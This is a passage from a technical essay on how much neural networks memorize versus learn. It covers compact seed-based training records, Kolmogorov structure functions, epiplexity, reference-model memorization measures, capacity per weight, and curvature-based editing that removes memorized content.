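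The record for each step in their system contains the seed, g, the step size and ε, and takes a few tens of bytes. Replaying a step from its record is slow, even though the processor never runs the model. For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, one step took 2.48 seconds to replay, so 20,000 steps would take almost 14 hours. The original training took 7.87 seconds per step on the GPU.

### One bit per step, and other successors

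*FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025) shortens the record further by keeping only the sign of g. The method is designed for federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without revealing their data. A server announces a seed, each device votes on whether to move forward or backward along the direction it generates, and all the devices take a fixed-size step the way the majority voted. On a model with 13 billion weights, FeedSign averaged about 6 points below ordinary fine-tuning across 11 tasks, while MeZO averaged about 3 points below.

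At one bit per step, the record of 10,000 steps takes 1,250 bytes, though Cai and colleagues write that it takes less than 200. Compression can't close this gap, because the direction z is as likely as its opposite, so without the data each sign is as unpredictable as a coin flip. Even so, 1,250 bytes is tiny compared with the 24 gigabytes of weights whose change it describes.

*AdaMeZO* (2026) describes a version of MeZO with momentum, in which each step moves partly in the directions of earlier steps. The method stores past seeds and g values and uses the seeds to regenerate the most recent directions at each step, instead of storing a running average for every weight.

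Evolution strategies test many random changes at once. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) applies them to whole language models by adding random noise to several copies of the weights and measuring how much reward each copy earns on a task. The implementation in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives each copy a 32-bit seed, which reproduces its noise for every part of the model. *DART-ES* (2026) likewise stores the seeds and rewards instead of the noise.

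These programs keep seeds and rewards to save memory during training, but a complete list of both would also describe the fine-tuned model. If one initial seed generates all the others, each update adds only its rewards to the list. With 30 copies and 16 bits per reward, each update would take 60 bytes, or 30 times as much as a step of MeZO. An exact replay would also have to repeat the rounding errors that arise when the program adds noise to the weights in place and subtracts it after each test.

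## Telling memorized content from learned structure

Suppose a network trains on a million random 32-bit strings, each labelled with its parity, except that 10,000 labels chosen at random are flipped. The strings take 32 million bits, and the labels take another million. A program that computes parity needs a few hundred bits. Listing the flipped labels takes about 80,800 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 10,000 labels from a million.

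Training might produce a network that computes parity and gets the 10,000 flipped labels wrong, or one that has also stored these exceptions and gets every training label right. The parity rule is learned structure because it also holds for new strings, while the exceptions are memorized content because they concern particular training examples and don't help predict new labels. If the two networks are checkpoints of the same run, the seed bound is about 33 million bits for both, roughly 400 times the difference in information between them. A requential code would be much shorter, but its length would still be a single total for the rule and the exceptions.

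### Splitting a description into structure and noise

A two-part code sends a model and then the data given the model, so the rule seems to belong in the first part and the exceptions in the second. In 1974 Andrey Kolmogorov proposed using finite sets of strings as models. The sender describes a set S that contains the string x, then gives the position of x in a list of the set's members. This takes K(S) + log<sub>2</sub>|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members.

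In the table, x is the sequence of a million labels, the recipient already has the input strings, and the parity rule takes 300 bits.

| Set S | Bits for the set | Bits for the position | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sequences of a million labels | about 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Parity with any 10,000 labels flipped | 300 | 80,800 | 81,100 |
| The same, with the flips in the first half specified | 40,700 | 40,400 | 81,100 |
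| Only the actual labels | 81,100 | 0 | 81,100 |

The last three rows tie on the total, so minimizing it doesn't separate the rule from the exceptions. Grünwald and Vitányi call a set optimal if its total equals K(x) up to a constant, and they point out that the set containing only x always qualifies, although using it would count every accident in the data as structure. They therefore pick the simplest optimal set, called the minimal sufficient statistic. The description of this set contains the structure in x, and the position of x within the set is noise.

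For the labels, this is the 300-bit set. The network that learned only the rule corresponds to that row, and the network that also stored the exceptions corresponds to the last row. The second network's model is 80,800 bits longer than it needs to be, and those extra bits are its memorized content.

Kolmogorov's structure function shows where the change from structure to noise occurs:

h<sub>x</sub>(α) = the smallest log<sub>2</sub>|S| among sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α.

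For the labels, h<sub>x</sub> stays near a million until α reaches 300, when the model has enough bits to describe the rule, and then drops to 80,800. The remaining bits of the model describe exceptions to the rule. Each one halves the set and so saves one bit in specifying the labels' position within it, until h<sub>x</sub> reaches zero at α = 81,100.

*Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* (Vereshchagin and Vitányi) proves that, within some obvious constraints, every possible shape of graph occurs for some string. For certain strings the simplest optimal set contains only the string itself, so all of their information is structure and none is noise. Coin flips will hardly ever produce such a string. *Algorithmic statistics* (Vereshchagin and Shen, 2016) shows that a random draw from a distribution P is atypical for P by more than c bits with probability at most 2<sup>−c</sup>,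 so data from a simple source nearly always have a simple model. Vereshchagin and Shen regard it as a philosophical question whether strings without a simple model occur in the real world.

Koppel's definition of a string's sophistication, quoted in *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?*, is the size of the part of a minimal description that describes the string's structure. In *Meaningful Information*, Vitányi allows the model to be any computable function that gives an output for every input. Without that condition, a universal computer could serve as the model for every string, and the whole program for the string would count as noise. Vitányi's example is a record of astronomical observations, where the model contains the laws of gravity and the rest of the description contains the measurement errors. A long string of coin flips has high complexity but almost no sophistication.

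### Why nobody can compute these quantities

Checking whether a set is optimal requires comparing its total with K(x), which no program can compute. A search can still run all short programs in parallel and keep the set with the lowest total so far. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, under any limit on K(S), the set with the shortest two-part code also fits x as well as possible, up to small terms. The search eventually reaches such a set, but nobody can tell when it has. No algorithm can produce steadily improving estimates of how well the best set fits that reach any useful precision.

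Sophistication is no easier to determine. *m-sophistication* (2010) shows that no algorithm can approximate a related quantity, coarse sophistication, from above or below, even with a very large allowance for error. *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) attributes the difficulty to two coupled searches, one for the model and one for the best way to specify x given the model. Finzi and colleagues note that Chaitin's limit also applies, because a string of high sophistication has high Kolmogorov complexity. No one can prove that a particular string's sophistication exceeds a constant, typically a few thousand bits. This means no one can prove that a language model contains even a megabyte of structure, as measured by sophistication.

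Another problem would remain even if we could compute everything, because the optimal set can miss content that the network memorized. Suppose the flips came from a pseudorandom generator with a 64-bit seed and 2,000 bits of code. The labels then have a description of about 2,400 bits, far less than 81,100, so the set of all sequences with 10,000 flips is no longer optimal. A better set contains one label sequence for each possible seed. Its description consists of the parity rule and the generator, and the seed is the only noise. The 80,800 bits of exceptions are no longer part of the description, but the network still had to store them because it never found the seed.

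### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues deal with seeded noise by limiting the time a model may take. Their models are programs that, within a time limit T, can both compute the probability of a given string and draw random strings with those probabilities. For data X from a random source, they choose the program P that minimizes

|P| + the average of log<sub>2</sub>(1/P(X)),

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the epiplexity of X, and the average code length of the data under that program is the time-bounded entropy. If several programs tie, the shortest one counts.

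Because of the average over X, storing the random details of one data set does not improve a model. In the parity example, X would be the labels before the flips are drawn. A program that lists the flips from one draw is 80,800 bits longer and no better at predicting the next draw. The best program therefore contains only the rule and the number of flips, so the epiplexity is a few hundred bits and the time-bounded entropy is about 80,800 bits.

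The same holds if the flips come from a generator whose seed the observer doesn't know. For an observer limited to polynomial time, nearly all the bits from a good generator count as entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove that the epiplexity of n such bits is at most c + nε, where c is a constant and ε is the observer's negligible advantage in telling the bits from coin flips.

The theorem assumes a random seed. If the seed is always 42, X has only one possible value, and a fast program can print it by running the generator. The entropy falls to zero, and the epiplexity is at most the length of the generator plus the seed. So whether the flips count as noise depends on both the time limit and what the observer knows.

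Finzi and colleagues also measured both quantities for their three cellular automaton rules, with predictions 48 steps ahead and 100 million tokens of data for each rule.

| Rule | Behaviour | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | periodic | low | low |
| 30 | apparently random | maximal | almost none |
| 54 | complex but partly predictable | medium | high |

The result for rule 30 depends on how far ahead the model has to predict. In another experiment, language models learned to predict rule 30 eight steps ahead as well as possible, but they could not fully reconstruct the starting row from the result. Order also mattered for chess games. Both the epiplexity and the entropy were higher when the final board came before the list of moves than when it came after, although the two orders contain the same information. Working out the moves from the board probably requires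 a better understanding of chess than updating a board move by move.

Epiplexity describes a data source and a computing budget, not a particular network. It measures the structure that the best model within that budget would contain. A given network may have learned less structure and also memorized a great deal. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity by training networks of different sizes for different lengths of time and choosing the shortest two-part code for each budget. They measured the part of the code that describes the model with a requential code or with the area under the loss curve and above the final loss. These estimates are easiest to interpret when each training example is used only once, because a requential code keeps growing if the run repeats its data.

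The proven lower bounds are also much smaller than the measured values. Assuming that secure cryptography is possible, Finzi and colleagues prove that some sources have an epiplexity that grows at least as fast as a constant times log n, where n is the length of the data in bits. For a trillion bits, log<sub>2</sub> n is about 40. The much larger values for text were measured with trained networks, and a better code could lower them.

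### Measuring memorization against a reference model

Morris and colleagues measure how much a particular network has memorized by comparing it with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. A model that correctly answers "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" may have stored the answer or computed it. If the reference model can also do the arithmetic, the correct answer is not evidence of memorization.

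Their formal definition uses Kolmogorov complexity. The unintended memorization of x is K(x|reference) − K(x|reference, network), the number of bits by which the network shortens the description of x for someone who already has the reference model. In practice they use predicted probabilities:

memorized bits = log<sub>2</sub>(1/p<sub>ref</sub>(x)) − log<sub>2</sub>(1/max(p<sub>ref</sub>(x), p<sub>net</sub>(x))).

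If the reference assigns x a code of 200 bits and the network assigns it 150, the network has memorized 50 bits about x. If the reference predicts x better than the network does, the measured memorization is zero.

To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues trained GPT-style models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights on uniformly random sequences. Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. Because the sequences were random, a model could predict them better than a uniform guess only by memorizing them. The models memorized small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the number of memorized bits leveled off at a limit nearly proportional to the number of weights, about 3.6 bits per weight.

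One model with 6.86 million weights memorized 25.1 million bits, or 3.1 megabytes, in 16-bit arithmetic. That equals about 35,700 of the random sequences in full, but less than a quarter of the 110 million bits in the weight file. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic doubled the size of the weights but raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. These figures are lower limits on what the architectures could hold, because gradient descent may not find the best way to store data.

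### Millions of stored bits with a short description

Morris and colleagues repeated each measurement with five random seeds. The seed determined both the data and the initial weights, so if training was deterministic, K(w) for the model that stored 25 million bits is at most the length of the scripts and the seed, perhaps a few kilobytes.

The weights still store information about the sequences. Someone who has the weights but not the seed can reconstruct the sequences from a message 25 million bits shorter than they would otherwise need. The weights don't help someone who has the seed, because they can already produce every sequence by running the generator.

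The formal definition and the measurement therefore give very different results for this data set. K(x) for the whole data set is only a few kilobytes, so no network can reduce it by millions of bits, and the definition gives almost no memorization. The measurement gives 25 million bits because its reference model cannot find the seed. It measures information for an observer with limited computing power, much as time-bounded entropy does. Morris and colleagues make a related point when they note that restricting the reference model's computing power connects their measure to an existing theory of usable information.

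The measurement is arguably more useful here than the definition, because someone worried about a network leaking its training data needs to know what an ordinary user, who doesn't have the seed, could extract from it.

### Memorization of ordinary text

A network trained on text memorizes and learns at the same time. Morris and colleagues trained networks on 64-token sequences of web text with all duplicates removed. The amount memorized rose with the size of the data set, as it had for random sequences, until the data exceeded the network's capacity, and then began to fall. Loss on new text rose as the data approached capacity and fell rapidly beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. They suggest that a network without room for every example has to share information between examples, and that this makes it generalize. The improvement starts at about the data size this explanation predicts,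 but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations.

In another test, the networks were given the first 32 tokens of a sequence to see whether they would produce the rest. Networks trained on very small datasets completed every training sequence. Those trained on large datasets completed training sequences almost exactly as often as sequences they had never trained on, so these completions came from generalization.

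However, an average can hide individual cases. A model with 20 million weights, trained past its capacity, reproduced an entire Japanese sequence from its first token. Seventeen of the 20 sequences it had memorized most contained text in languages such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, which were rare in the mostly English data.

### How much depends on the reference model

In the parity example, the number of memorized bits depends strongly on the reference. The table gives this number for the two networks under three possible references.

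| Reference model | Network with the rule only | Network with the rule and exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Gives every label probability 1/2 | more than 900,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Knows parity and the 1 percent error rate | 0 | 80,800 |
| Knows parity, the generator and the seed | 0 | 0 |

Only the middle reference gives the intended answer, and choosing it requires knowing the rule in advance. Experimenters can do this for random sequences because they know the distribution, but nobody knows the true distribution of English.

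Morris and colleagues tried two substitutes for it: a network of the same size trained on the entire data set, and the model with the lowest loss on the evaluation text, which may be much larger. A strong reference model can hide memorization. Suppose a small network would need 200 bits for a sentence it had never trained on, but needs only 190 after training on it, so it has memorized ten bits. If a larger reference model needs only 180, the measured memorization is zero. Some of the decline in measured memorization on large text data sets could therefore reflect the small network's weaker English rather than less memorization. A reference of the same size avoids this problem, and the amount memorized per sequence also fell with that reference as the training set grew.

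The reference model may also have memorized the sentence, because Morris and colleagues trained it on a larger collection that included the small network's data. This matters most for rare and distinctive passages, which are the most likely to be memorized. Retraining the small network without the sentence would give a better comparison, but doing this for every sentence would take far too much computation.

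These objections affect the text results much more than they affect the estimate of 3.6 bits of capacity per weight. They don't undermine the broad finding that networks retain less about each example when they train on more data.

### When a learner has to store irrelevant details

In *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020) prove that some tasks require a network to memorize content, although the definition of memorized content suggests that a network could do without it. In one of these tasks, each example is a string of d bits from one of many groups. Members of a group agree at certain fixed positions, and their other bits are random. The learner sees labelled examples and must then say which group a new string belongs to.

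For example, suppose d is 10,000 and each group has 1,000 fixed positions. A learner that has seen only one member of a group can't tell which positions are fixed. But a new member will match the old one in about 5,500 places, while a string from another group will match it in about 5,000, give or take 50. Storing the whole string therefore works very well, even though 9,000 of its bits have nothing to do with the group.

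With 20 members of the group, the learner can find the fixed positions, because a random position almost never has the same value in all 20. It can then discard the random ones. Just 20 fixed positions are enough to distinguish the group from thousands of others. Storing a position and its value together takes about 15 bits, so 20 of them take about 300 bits, compared with 10,000 for the stored string.

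Brown and colleagues show that in such cases every learner with nearly optimal accuracy must store a lot of information about its training data, whatever algorithm or type of model it uses. They measure this by I(X; M|P), the information that the model M contains about the training data X for an observer who already knows the true distribution P. For n examples of d bits each, it is at least a constant fraction of nd. The reference model of Morris and colleagues plays the same role as P, but only approximates the true distribution.

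The result depends on many groups having only one example in the training set and on the learner not knowing the distribution P. A learner that knew P could write down the best classifier without using the data, so it would store nothing about the examples. Brown and colleagues assume that the groups are independent, which is not true of real text and images, but they expect weaker versions of the result to hold without this assumption. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities* (2025) continues this work and finds that memorization is necessary in certain high-dimensional tasks when only one training example is relevant.

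So an observer who knows the distribution can separate memorized content from learned structure even when the learner cannot. Deleting everything that looks specific to one example would also delete what the network needs to recognize rare groups. Brown and colleagues point out that examples from these groups often contain the most sensitive details. In experiments on artificial data, they recovered such examples from neural networks and simpler classifiers just by querying the trained models.

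### What compression removes first

If learned structure takes up less space than memorized content, compressing a network should damage the memorized content first. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*. They generated structured integer sequences from short arithmetic formulas, made random sequences from the same integers, and trained separate GPT-2 models on each kind. They then rounded the weights more and more coarsely and measured how well each model still predicted its training sequences. The models lost the ability to predict the random sequences far sooner than the structured ones.

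Lotfi and colleagues interpret this as a difference between recalling facts and recognizing patterns. They cite earlier work in which smaller language models lost factual recall before they lost the ability to learn from examples in a prompt. However, the experiment used random integers as a stand-in for facts. It also used different networks for the two kinds of data, so it doesn't show that rounding can separate them within a single network. A network that has learned a simple rule may also have more spare capacity, and that alone could let it tolerate coarser weights.

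### Looking for memorized content in the weights

Researchers have also tried to find the weights that hold memorized content. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarizes evidence that a memorized paragraph is not stored in one place in a language model. Certain tokens at the start of the paragraph trigger parts of what follows, and the model fills the gaps with its general knowledge of language. *Reason to Rote* (2025) reports something similar for models that memorized wrong answers in a reasoning task. The parts of the network that produced correct answers to new questions appeared to be a subset of the parts that produced the memorized answers, so memorization seemed to build on the general method instead of replacing it.

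If so, removing the memorized answers should reveal the correct ones, and an experiment on images supports this. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, trained an image classifier with 86 million weights on data in which 10 percent of the images had random labels. They then removed parts of the weights according to curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends as the weights move in a given direction.

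A memorized example typically has a few directions of very high curvature, but these differ from one example to the next. If a direction has a curvature of 100 for one image and zero for 999 others, its average curvature is 0.1. A direction with a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 images has an average of 1. Averaging curvature over a data set therefore makes the directions that store individual examples look flat, while those that many examples share remain curved.

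Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from the signals entering each weight matrix and the gradients at its output. In two layers of the image classifier, they kept just enough of the most curved directions to account for 75 percent of the total curvature and removed the rest.

| Image classifier | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the memorized random label | 81.6% | 3.5% |
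| Gives the true label for those images | 10.5% | 66.5% |
| Accuracy on new images | 67.0% | 71.7% |

This is similar to removing the stored exceptions from the parity network so that only the rule remains. The classifier could already recognize most of the mislabelled images, but the stored labels had been overriding that ability.

The separation was less clean in a language model with 7 billion weights. Merullo and colleagues edited three layers and tested passages that the model had almost always recited before. Exact recitation fell to 3.4 percent for passages from the training data and 16.1 percent for a separate set of historical quotations. The average code length of other text rose by about 0.26 bits per token. The edit didn't need a list of passages to remove, but the researchers used known memorized passages to choose the layers.

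The edit affected other abilities to very different degrees. On tests of logical reasoning, the edited model kept 95 to 106 percent of its original score. It kept 74 to 86 percent on questions that required recalling facts, and it retained common facts, such as a country's largest city, much better than rare ones, such as the name of a company's chief executive. On mathematics it kept only 66 to 74 percent. In one word problem it wrote out the same reasoning as before, then added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220 instead of 260.

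Merullo and colleagues suggest either that arithmetic relies on directions that few other tasks use, or that a model of this size has memorized some of the sums. If the first explanation is right, low average curvature identifies directions that are rarely used, and these need not hold memorized content. For example, a method for adding numbers is learned structure even if few sentences in the training data require it.
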